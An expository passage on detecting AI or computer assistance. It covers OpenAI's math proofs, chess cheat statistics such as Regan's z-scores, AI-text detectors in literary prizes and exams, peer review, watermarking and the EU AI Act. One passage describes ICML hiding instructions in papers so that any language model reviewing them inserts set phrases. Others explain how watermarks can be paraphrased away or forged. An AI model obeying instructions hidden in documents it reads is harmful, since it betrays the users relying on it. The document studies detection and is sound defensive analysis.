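The next day, 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs, while others clarified the conditions under which a result holds. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point, and OpenAI planned to add more.

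Readers have to check the remaining 58% themselves, which can take specialists months for a single major result. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Lean would catch a sign error if the incorrect step were part of a formal proof. But a proof that Lean accepts may still establish something that mathematicians already knew or don't find interesting.

Press reports disagree about whether OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians has confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them, but has said that the collection includes solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. Experts could not have properly reviewed 722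 research manuscripts in so short a time, so it is safer to treat the results without Lean proofs as unconfirmed.

OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to a single AI agent. Checking the proofs in Lean cannot confirm this, because a proof is equally valid whether a model found it alone or had a mathematician's help. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing used. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that the single-prompt claim should count as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

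### Mistakes in the standard and in the research

People make mistakes about difficult mathematics too, even when they are writing the answer key. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test language models. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it had corrected errors in 42% of all the problems. (That this is also the share of OpenAI's main results with Lean versions is a coincidence.)

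A faulty answer key can hide the fact that one model is better than another. If the key is wrong on 10 problems out of 100, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 90, the same as a model that fails on those 10 and solves the rest. The stronger model's correct answers look like mistakes until someone rechecks the key. When several strong models agree on an answer that contradicts the key, that is a good reason to recheck it, though the models may all have made the same mistake.

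The opposite problem appears in research without an answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

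Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be too critical of an approach that differs from their own. They may also have been unusually able to see what was wrong because they had already worked on the same questions. A referee who receives an AI-produced paper on a new question doesn't have that advantage, and Lean can't make up for its absence because nobody has a formal definition of good research.

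## Games: finding computer help when no human can match the computer

What counts as good work is settled in chess, unlike in research, because an engine can identify the best move in nearly any position. Officials therefore use engines to detect players who secretly had computer help. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com, a site with about 200 million members, closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules. That figure is second-hand, but it gives an idea of the scale. Whether a player had help is a question of identification, but most of the evidence comes from verification, because officials begin by measuring how good the moves were.

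### How Regan's method works

FIDE, the international chess federation, relies on a method by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master. An engine analyses every position a player faced and records the move it rates best and how much worse the alternatives are. A statistical model then estimates how likely someone with the player's rating is to choose each move. Adding up the probabilities for the engine's top moves gives the number of times such a player is expected to match the engine.

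The last step compares this expectation with what happened. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a result and its expected value, where the standard deviation measures how much results normally vary by chance. If *r* is the predicted probability of a match in one position, the formula, as given by Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, is

*z* = (observed matches − sum of *r*) / √(sum of *r*(1 − *r*)).

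In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan (2025) compares matching the engine to tossing a coin. A strong amateur rated about 2100 matches the engine Stockfish about 50 times in 100 moves, with a standard deviation of about 5. If the player matches it 70 times, the result is (70 − 50)/5, or 4, standard deviations above the expected number, so *z* is 4. The expected number rises only from 39 for a player rated 1400 to 61 for one rated 2800, about the level of the world's best.

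This comparison with a broad average is only a screening test, which takes about an hour after the games finish. The full test takes hours per game and considers the particular positions the player faced, because some positions have only one sensible move, which almost anyone would find. In the invented example below, the player always finds the obvious moves and finds the best move in 37.5% of the other positions.

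| Positions among the 100 | Expected matches | Standard deviation | *z* for 70 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad average, as in screening | 50 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 20 obvious, 80 difficult | 50 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 40 obvious, 60 difficult | 62.5 | 3.75 | 2.0 |

The same 70 matches look very suspicious in the second row and unremarkable in the third. According to Regan, a full test most often shows that the player had unusually clear-cut positions, and the score falls.

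The full method combines three measures. The first counts matches with the engine's first choice, the second also counts moves the engine rates as equally good, and the third measures how much value the player's moves lost. A player who often chooses the second-best move may still stand out if those moves lose almost nothing.

Regan also fixes the procedure in advance. An engine often changes its preferred move during its search, and someone who already suspects a player may count a move as a match if the engine preferred it at any point. They may also pick out the ten moves that matched and ignore the rest of the game.

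### Rare scores and FIDE's thresholds

An honest player has roughly a 1 in 30,000 chance of a z-score of 4 or more. But FIDE events with prizes produce nearly 100,000 individual results a year, so about three honest players should score that high every year. Someone who accused players just because they had the highest scores would be relying on a coincidence that was almost certain to happen to somebody.

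Regan gives the example of a player rated in the 1400s who reached 75 on the screening scale (a z-score of 5) in 2023 but scored only 4 points out of 9. If screening scores followed the bell curve exactly, an honest score this high would occur only about once in 35 years. The player might have had help and still done badly, but extreme screening scores may also be more common than the curve predicts. Regan says only the full test is suitable for a statistical judgement.

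FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set the threshold at 5.00 for games played in person and 4.25 for games played online. An honest player reaches 5.00 about once in 3.5 million results and 4.25 about once in almost 100,000. A player who exceeds the threshold is presumed to have cheated and has to rebut the presumption if FIDE starts proceedings. The regulations approve only Regan's method. FIDE approved an update to its fair-play definitions in December 2025, so details may have changed.

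A score from 2.50 up to the threshold can support other evidence but is not enough alone. Investigators consider physical evidence and what witnesses saw, and may ask grandmasters for their opinion. For online games, they can also use video. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating.

The online threshold is lower because cheating is more common online. Regan estimates that about 1 player in 10,000 cheats in person and about 1 in 50 online. Chess.com's *Hans Niemann Report* (2022) estimates that less than 0.14% of the site's players ever cheat. That figure is hard to compare with the monthly closures because one person can open many accounts. The table shows the odds that a player above the threshold cheated, calculated from these estimates with the earlier formula for false accusations.

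| Setting | *z* at least | Share who cheat | Odds if every cheat scores this high | Odds if one cheat in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the board | 4.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Over the board | 5.00 | 1 in 10,000 | 350 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| Online | 4.25 | 1 in 50 | 1,900 to 1 | 190 to 1 |
| Online | 4.25 | 0.14% | 130 to 1 | 13 to 1 |

FIDE gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the online threshold. The last column matters because many cheats take only occasional help and never reach a high score. The more of them there are, the weaker an extreme score is as evidence against a player, although 35 to 1 is still strong.

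### The Carlsen–Niemann dispute

On 4 September 2022, the world champion Magnus Carlsen lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, then 19, at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day and later accused Niemann of cheating. His reasons, reported in KEYT's *Chess organization will investigate cheating allegations made by world champion Magnus Carlsen*, were that Niemann's progress seemed unusual and that Niemann had not appeared tense or fully focused at critical moments, while outplaying Carlsen "in a way I think only a handful of players can do".

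These were a champion's impressions of an opponent's strength and behaviour. The champion did not identify any move as an engine's. Niemann admitted to cheating online when he was 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating over the board.

Chess.com had closed Niemann's account the day after the game and withdrawn his invitation to a tournament with a $1 million prize fund. In October it published its report, partly to defend those decisions. The company alleged he had "likely cheated" in more than 100 online games between 2015 and 2020, including some for prize money, which contradicted his public account. According to the report, he had confessed to a Chess.com executive in a private call in 2020. Regan told the company he also believed Niemann had cheated in events in 2015 and 2017 and in many matches in 2020.

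Experts evidently agree that Niemann had computer help online, but the number of games remains in dispute. The headline of WebJosh's *Probe says Hans Niemann didn’t cheat against Magnus Carlsen* gives FIDE's figure as up to 55.

For games played in person, by contrast, Chess.com found a "lack of concrete statistical evidence" that Niemann had cheated against Carlsen or in any other game, though it considered his rise unusual. He ranked sixth among 13 comparable players in 2022 on Chess.com's own score for strength of play. According to Chess.com's *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*, Regan examined the Sinquefield Cup and 13 other tournaments for FIDE and found no statistical evidence of cheating.

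Meanwhile, amateurs had circulated what they took to be proof. ChessBase's *The Hans Niemann case* describes a video about ten games in which Niemann's moves had a "100% correlation" with an engine's. ChessBase, which makes the software that produced the figure, advises against using the figure to detect cheating, because strong players can reach high values in simple games. Chess.com used its own measure and found that Niemann had a smaller share of nearly perfect games than most similar players.

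FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* reports that investigators found no evidence that Niemann had cheated at the Sinquefield Cup or in other over-the-board tournaments of the previous three years. FIDE's ethics commission nevertheless held that Carlsen's suspicion had been reasonable, given Niemann's confession and Chess.com's report. It acquitted Carlsen of making a reckless accusation but fined him €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. Niemann had also sued Carlsen for damages, and they settled in August 2023.

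Help with a single move adds at most one match to a player's total, which barely changes the z-score. The analysis of Niemann's games is therefore strong evidence against regular engine use but much weaker evidence against one hint in one game. The same would be true for any grandmaster, so this limitation is no reason to suspect Niemann in particular.

### What strong players can spot

Chess.com employs grandmasters to judge how human a move looks. In its report, the company explains that people reject some winning moves because the moves break familiar principles, while an engine will play them. It also says stronger players are better at telling human moves from engine moves.

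The company's scores can't always show whether a player cheated, which may be why it wants human reviewers. It gives each player a Strength Score from 0 to 150, based on how closely their moves resemble the engine's. Pure engine use usually scores at least 125, and the best human scores over several games are about 100. Yet the grandmasters who confessed to cheating scored between about 70 and 103, all but one of them below 100. Those scores were high enough to attract attention but not to settle whether they had cheated, so analysts also looked at individual moves and how long the players had spent on them.

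The confessions suggest that the combined system often works, but they are little help in estimating how often it accuses honest players. Chess.com also gives players who admit cheating a chance to return, which could tempt an innocent player to confess. To measure the analysts' own skill, someone would have to give them a mix of honest and assisted games, withhold the computer analysis, and count both the honest games they flagged and the assisted games they missed.

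Even very strong players can make statistical mistakes. In July 2026, FIDE banned the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over his public statements about suspected cheats. Its ethics commission found that he had bullied other players and made unjustified accusations. The decision can be appealed.

According to the fair-play investigators cited in FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), Kramnik relied mainly on winning streaks, accuracy figures and performance ratings. The experts they consulted, including Regan, concluded that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal human play. Regan also found no evidence that Nakamura or the late grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky had cheated in Chess.com's weekly tournament for titled players.

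Even a winning streak that looks impossible can be likely if the player has played enough games. A player with a 90% chance of winning each game has only about a 1.5% chance of winning the next 40, but over 10,000 games that player should have about 15 separate streaks of at least 40 wins. Online grandmasters play many fast games, often against much weaker opponents.

The ethics commission did not rule on whether Kramnik's method was valid, because he had not fully disclosed it. He argued that he had published accurate statistics and asked for an investigation, and that he was not responsible for how other people interpreted the statistics.

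### Help with one or two moves

Keren measured how much a cheat can gain from very little help. Two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other, and a full-strength engine occasionally chose a move for White. Over a million games per condition, White averaged about 0.51 points without help, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Help with one random move made no real difference, and help with five raised the average only to 0.585.

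Choosing when to give help made a large difference. The best strategy was to compare what White would gain from help now with what it might gain by waiting. White scored 0.705 with one assisted move per game and 0.822 with two. A player would expect to score 0.705 against someone rated about 150 points lower. The *Hans Niemann Report* notes that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand once estimated that a single yes-or-no hint about whether a sacrifice works would also be worth about 150 points. Keren's players were weak engines, though, and a human accomplice might not choose the moment so well.

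Help like this leaves little evidence for Regan's method to detect. As an invented example, suppose a player rated 2100 plays nine games with 40 counted moves in each. Without help, the player would match the engine on about 180 of the 360 moves, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If the player gets help twice per game, in positions where they would have found the best move a quarter of the time, they will make about 13.5 extra matches, or 1.4 standard deviations.

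| Help received | Games | Average *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Every move | 1 | 6.3 |
| Two moves per game | 9 | 1.4 |
| Two moves per game | 28 | 2.5 |
| Two moves per game | 111 | 5.0 |

A cheat who copies every move can exceed FIDE's threshold in one game, much as 24 moves were enough in the earlier example. The occasional cheat needs, on average, more than 100 games to reach it, and officials must combine the results of all those games. After nine games, the occasional cheat's score is still well within the normal range.

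Computer help is also harder to detect among elite players because they match the engine more often without it. To reach a z-score of 5 in 100 moves, a player rated 1400 must match the engine on about 64 of them, while one rated 2800 must match it on 86.

Turk and Polson object that a count of matches doesn't show when they occurred. In a set of 60 easy positions and 40 hard ones, a player who normally finds the best move 70% of the time in the easy positions and 20% of the time in the hard ones would be expected to find 50. A cheat who finds 28 in the hard positions and only 22 in the easy ones also finds 50, so the z-score for matches is 0, even though few honest players would do better in the hard positions than in the easy ones. Chess.com says that sophisticated cheats sometimes play weaker moves on purpose, though perhaps not this many.

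The test checks whether a player's accuracy rises when the position becomes difficult. In simulations it detected blatant assistance 98% of the time but hardly ever detected subtle assistance. The simulated cheats also behaved in the way the test was designed to recognise, so its performance on real players is unknown.

An official who runs a test with a 1% false-positive rate after every round gives an honest player several chances to fail it. Turk and Polson instead keep a running score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average while the player is honest. An honest player's score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the official checks it.

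Cheating can be easier to detect in a large group of players than in any one of them. Regan's *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions* points out that if many players cheated, the average screening score would rise above the expected 50. If 2% of players had two assisted moves per game, as in the example, the average over nine games would rise by about 0.14. With 10,000 results, chance would usually move the average by only about 0.05. An analyst could detect this rise without good evidence against any one player, provided the formulas that predict the average are accurate to within about a tenth of a point.

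### Strong play and human-like play

Strength and resemblance to people are separate properties in a chess engine, so a developer can aim for humanlike play rather than trying to match Stockfish's strength. Keren describes Maia as a project that trains engines to predict the moves people make at various levels of skill. A Maia engine for players rated 1900 should therefore play roughly as well as they do and make many of the same mistakes.

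An engine that imitates human players could help a cheat avoid detection, although the cheat would give up most of an engine's strength. If someone rated 1500 copied an engine that imitated 1900-rated players, Regan's figures suggest that they would match Stockfish about 6 more times per 100 moves than expected for their rating. Over 360 moves, that gives a z-score of about 2.4, just below the level that FIDE accepts as supporting evidence. Winning more often would also raise the player's rating, and once it reached 1900, the method would find nothing unusual in their play.

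Models of human play can also help people look for cheats. Keren suggests comparing a player's moves with what people of the same rating usually play, or with the player's own past games. A judge with such a model could consider how surprising the moves are for that player, as well as how good they are.

In the BotPrize, a contest in which people and programs fought each other in a shooting game, judges rated how human each player seemed, without comparing its play to a best move. In 2012, they rated some of the programs as more human than the people. GPT-4.5 with its persona later had a similar result in conversation.

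The standard of human play also changes as people learn from machines. Keren cites a large study of professional Go, which found that players made better and more original decisions after programs surpassed them. A detector that compared today's professionals with those of 2010 might misclassify what today's players have learned as secret help. A test like Regan's could use Go engines to find the best moves, but it would need recent human games as its standard.

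*Detecting AI Assistance in Abstract Complex Tasks* (King, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a lay observer might not distinguish AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, from a champion, but that an informed observer almost certainly could. The paper does not test this claim, which is plausible when a program plays whole games at full strength but much less so when a person uses two of its moves.

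### Finding help where there is no agreed best move

King and colleagues' own experiment used a task with no recognisable style. The 398 participants turned two on-screen dials to move around an invisible landscape and tried to find its highest point. After each setting, they saw only the height at that location. Everyone searched four landscapes, two alone and two with a program's help. The researchers then trained neural networks to tell assisted searches from unassisted ones.

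The best network was right 86.6% of the time. The researchers say that even trained observers could not tell the difference, but they give no accuracy figure for people. They tuned the network on data from the same experiment, with the same helper, so it might do worse elsewhere. If one search in ten had involved help and the network made both kinds of error at the same rate, about 42% of the searches it flagged would have involved help.

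The network did not need information about the best answer. When it received only the settings that participants had tried and the height at each, it was right 82.8% of the time before final tuning. Adding the complete landscape and details of how participants had moved raised this only to 83.6%. The network apparently relied mostly on the program's way of searching, whether or not the search succeeded.

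Regan's method would be harder to apply to essays or legal arguments. It depends on an engine that can evaluate every move and on ratings that predict how well each player should do, and essays have no equivalent of either. A mathematics examination comes closer, since it has an answer key and a teacher could estimate how likely each student was to solve each problem. But an examination might have ten problems, while a tournament has hundreds of moves, so it would be hard to tell whether a student had help or just an unusually good day.

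Text detectors avoid the problem because, like the dial experiment, they look for a machine's habits rather than its superiority. They can therefore catch a mediocre machine-written essay, which a test based on quality would miss. But if a student takes only an idea from a chatbot and writes the essay alone, few of those habits appear in the text, much as a chess player who needs only a hint can find the remaining moves without help.

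A teacher could compare an essay with the student's earlier work, as Chess.com compares players with their past performance. The comparison may show a change, but students can improve quickly for honest reasons. Niemann's rapid rise also made people suspicious, and investigators had far more data from his over-the-board games than a teacher has, as well as an engine to evaluate every move.

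## Cases and rules outside the laboratory

Unlike an experimenter, a prize jury or an examiner usually has no record of who wrote each text, and a mistake can ruin an honest writer's reputation or reward someone for work they didn't do.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation runs a free competition for unpublished short fiction from Commonwealth countries. According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), readers and then a panel of five judges cut the 7,806 entries for 2026 to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. The British magazine Granta published the five stories in May.

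Readers soon questioned "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, the Caribbean winner. The researcher Nabeel Qureshi pointed to sentences he thought were typical of ChatGPT. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, ran the story through Pangram, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes his post of 18 May, in which he called the result "a Turing Test of sorts". The comparison is loose, because the judges were choosing the best stories and had not been asked to look for AI writing.

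Other readers then checked the remaining winners. The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’ wins* (2026) reports that Pangram classified the Maltese winner's story as entirely AI-generated and the Indian winner's as partly AI-generated. Nazir denied using AI and told The Observer that he dictates nearly everything to his phone and edits it lightly, because a chronic health condition makes long sessions at a desk difficult. The Indian winner also denied the accusation.

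Three flags among five stories would be strong evidence if Pangram's errors were rare and independent. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human stories, with independent errors, it would flag three or more out of five human stories only about once in 100,000 competitions. But the errors may not be independent, since the same panel chose all five stories and may have favoured a style that the detector associates with machines. Earlier winners offer a partial check. The Indian Express reports that Pangram had flagged none of them, while Scroll.in quotes a Pangram scientist as saying only that no winners before 2025 looked machine-written.

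The Commonwealth Foundation did not use a detector. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said in a statement of 19 May on the page *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that giving unpublished stories to an AI checker would raise problems of consent and ownership. She said the prize had to operate on trust until there was a reliable tool that avoided those problems.

Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said the magazine had shown the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) reports that Claude's answer described the story as "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but also pointed to passages with a kind of specific detail that models still struggle to produce unprompted. The answer could describe a story drafted by a machine and revised by a person, or the reverse, so it settled very little about who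 wrote the story.

The answer came from a chatbot, but Rowe, in *Literary prize winner accused of using AI in award-winning story*, reported for the radio station LBC that Granta had reviewed the story and reached this conclusion itself. A reader of that report would have thought that literary editors had judged the story. Granta was more cautious in its own note, saying the stories would stay online until "definite evidence" appeared.

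Many people mocked Granta for asking a chatbot. Desai and colleagues later wrote that the magazine had been "just a few months early", because the general models of late 2026 matched trained detectors in their tests. That is a fair defence of the method, but Claude's answer in May still wasn't good evidence about this story.

The Foundation's review lasted about a month and used no AI tools. Farook's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) describes detailed discussions with all the regional winners about how they had written their stories. The reviewers also examined working drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. On 22 June the Foundation announced that it was satisfied that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories. On 30 June it gave Nazir the overall prize of £5,000.

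Drafts can show how a story developed, which a detector cannot show. They are not conclusive, because someone could type out machine text and revise it over several days, but faking a convincing history takes work and an interviewer might expose it. The accusation against Nazir remains unproven, and outsiders cannot weigh this evidence against Pangram's scores because the Foundation's statement describes it without reproducing it.

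By then Granta had ended a 14-year publishing arrangement. The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026) quotes the magazine as saying it was protecting its editorial integrity. The Foundation later delayed the opening of the 2027 prize until January to review its entry rules, according to The Indian Express' *AI scandal fallout* (2026).

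### Other institutions, other decisions

In October 2026 much the same thing happened to the Caine Prize for African Writing. Days after the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won with "The Blue Fighter", The Atlantic published an article suggesting that AI had written it. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* that Pangram had flagged the whole story except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza said he had written the story himself, drawing on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic crisis.

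For this review, according to the Caine Prize's *Press*, an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of four drafts, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The organisers also interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. They found no evidence that he had used generative AI, and on 11 November they confirmed the award.

In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), The Atlantic defended its article by arguing that the public had an interest in knowing that one of the most accurate detectors had classified this story as almost entirely AI and all 25 previous winners as entirely human. Those 25 stories are a better control than a general collection of human texts because they won the same prize. But the sample is small, and a detector that wrongly flagged 11% of such stories would still have about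 a 5% chance of flagging none of the 25.

NPR reports that the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, removed a novel by Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after an investigation, although he denied using AI. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* describes two cases from earlier in the year, one involving the publisher Hachette and the other the *New York Times*. The Independent's *New Zealand’s top book award disqualifies two prominent authors over AI artwork* describes a 2025 dispute over book covers.

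| Case | Main evidence of AI use | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth prize story | Readers' impressions and a detector | Award stood after a review of drafts |
| Caine Prize story | A detector | Award stood after a forensic review of drafts |
| Novel on the Goncourt longlist | The organisers' investigation | Organisers removed the novel |
| *Shy Girl*, a novel from Hachette | A detector score of 78% | Publisher withdrew the novel |
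| Book review in the *New York Times* | The reviewer's admission | Newspaper stopped working with him |
| Two New Zealand book covers | The publisher's confirmation | Organisers disqualified both authors |

The last two cases are the only ones in which someone who knew how the work was made confirmed the use of AI. Even this confirmation did not guarantee a fair result, since the New Zealand authors had not made their covers, and their publisher said he had submitted the designs before the organisers announced the rule against AI.

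A writer can also suffer after being cleared. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still trusted the Pangram score and treated anyone who disputed it as hostile to technology. Ellah Wakatama, the chair of the Caine Prize, considers the accusations racist, and NPR notes that many of the writers accused in 2026 were Black. A 2023 study found that many detectors of the time misclassified writing by non-native speakers of English, but NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such false positives. Even a detector that treats every text equally can harm some writers more than others if people mostly run it on those writers' work, because only writers whose work is checked can be falsely accused.

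The Caine Prize changed its rules for 2027 to require declarations about AI use, and it has promised to publish a procedure for handling suspicions. According to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), machine-written text will be ineligible even if a person has rewritten it, though writers may use grammar and spelling tools. The organisers will need a writer's consent before they run a detector. The consent rule limits only the organisers, so any reader can still check a story after publication.

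### Suspicion in book reviews

Most people who suspect machine work never start an investigation, but some complain in public. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia checked a sample of the scores by hand.

Reviewers voiced this suspicion in 4.4% of the critical reviews. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category, including 5.7% for gardening. The 35% figure is based on only 37 reviews, 13 of which voiced the suspicion, so the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 50%.

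Dibia distinguishes two forms of suspicion. In the "ambient" form, reviewers use "AI-generated" as a general complaint about formulaic or shallow writing. In the "corroborated" form, several reviewers of the same book give specific evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who doesn't seem to exist. This form occurs mostly with a few self-published books about generative AI. It is better evidence because readers can recognise a leftover chatbot reply without judging the style. However, reviewers can read one another's comments, so similar accusations may not be independent.

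Reviews that mention AI complain more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critical reviews do. These reviewers may be treating low quality as a sign of machine writing, which would lead them to mistake bad human writing for AI work.

A book's subject can also make readers think of AI. Alternatively, books about generative AI may contain more machine text, since that category has the highest proportion of self-published titles. Dibia doesn't know who wrote the books and so cannot separate these explanations. Buyers may not be able to tell from the average rating either. The book that attracted the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

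### An examination with hidden machine answers

These cases do not show how much machine work went unsuspected. If readers raised the alarm about three machine-written stories in a year, newspapers would report the same three disputes whether there had been three such stories or three hundred. The disputes also do not give a false-positive rate, because after a writer is cleared there is usually no independent record to show whether the detector or the organisers made the mistake.

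To count how often markers miss machine work, someone has to submit it and keep a record. Scarfe and colleagues did this at the University of Reading and published the results in 2024 as *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. They submitted GPT-4's answers to at-home examinations in five undergraduate psychology modules, using the names of 33 invented students. The markers did not know about the experiment.

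The markers flagged only two of the machine's submissions and raised no concern about the other 94%. The machine's grades averaged half a grade boundary above those of real students.

That result is dated, because it describes GPT-4 and the marking practice of 2023. Models have since become much better at answering examination questions, but trained detectors have also become very accurate and markers are probably more suspicious, so it is unclear what a repeat would find.

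The lecturers in Fiedler and Döpke's experiment, who recognised more than half of the machine texts, knew to look for them, whereas the Reading markers were simply marking. The two studies used different texts, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of being told to look, but laboratory figures may well overstate what people notice during ordinary work. Unlike participants in an experiment, who can guess freely, markers also have to justify any concern they raise.

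The Reading study could not measure false accusations in the same way. Some of the real students may also have used AI, so the researchers had no group of answers they knew to be entirely human.

### Peer review

Academic conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers anonymously, and a busy reviewer may be tempted to have a language model write the review. In November 2025, Pangram analysed about 76,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, *Nature* reported.

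The total number of flagged reviews is more reliable than any single accusation. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of human reviews, fewer than 400 of the roughly 16,000 flagged reviews would be mistakes. The conference could be confident that it had a problem, but it could not tell which flags were wrong.

In 2026 ICML, another large machine-learning conference, checked for language-model use among reviewers who had agreed not to use the models. The organisers hid text in the papers telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from a very long list, so a person would almost never use both by chance. In March they rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the agreement.

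This evidence doesn't depend on what machine writing usually looks like, and the organisers can explain it to the accused reviewers. But the trap catches only reviewers who give the whole file to a model and leave the phrases in, so the 497 don't include those who copied out the text or deleted an odd phrase.

A further risk in peer review is that an editor who uses a machine only to check whether a person wrote a review could also learn who wrote it. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the reviewer for 78% of a set of reviews from *Nature* journals, all published after its training data ended.

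### Marking the output at its source

The ICML organisers succeeded because they had planted a mark before anyone wrote a review. The company that runs a language model can similarly mark everything the model writes with a statistical watermark.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from many candidates with different probabilities. A method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more probable. The division looks random and changes with every token. Readers don't notice the change in probabilities, because there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence.

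Someone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens. If half of the vocabulary is green each time, about half of the tokens in unmarked text will be green by chance. For *G* green tokens among *T*, the test is

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

Suppose 130 of a passage's 200 tokens are green. Unmarked text of that length would average 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2. Unmarked text would score this high roughly once in 90,000 passages. A 50-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens has a *z* of only 2.1, which is weak evidence.

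The calculation resembles Regan's test for chess. Like obvious moves, tokens that the model was almost certain to produce provide little evidence. Computer code and exact quotations contain many such tokens, so they are harder to watermark than an essay.

With a watermark, the maker deliberately increases the total variation distance between machine text and human text, in a way that only someone with the key can easily use. The judge doesn't need taste or knowledge of the subject. The method works equally well on a proof that no mathematician could have written, but it doesn't show whether the proof is correct.

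The judge does need the maker's cooperation, because the company has to add the watermark and then provide the key or a checking service. Google has done part of this with SynthID-Text, a related method that it uses in Gemini. In 2024 Google's researchers reported a test on nearly 20 million responses, in which users' ratings showed no loss of quality. But anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can switch the watermark off, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

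People can also remove or fake a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that paraphrasing text with another model could greatly weaken its watermark, and that an attacker could learn enough about a watermark to imitate it. The attacker could then make another person's honest work look machine-made.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made some of this cooperation a legal duty. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, but the article doesn't prescribe watermarks or any other method. Providers of chatbots must also make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

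Organisations that use AI systems have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments gave providers whose systems were already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to introduce the machine-readable marking.

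The Act would give a literary prize only limited help. A short story is not normally published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, so the disclosure rule for text would not usually require its author to disclose the use of AI. The prize could look for the provider's mark, but a writer might have removed it by rewriting the story. Article 50 also exempts systems from marking text where they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user wrote. Lightly polished human text can therefore remain unmarked, and it was also the hardest kind for machine judges to classify.
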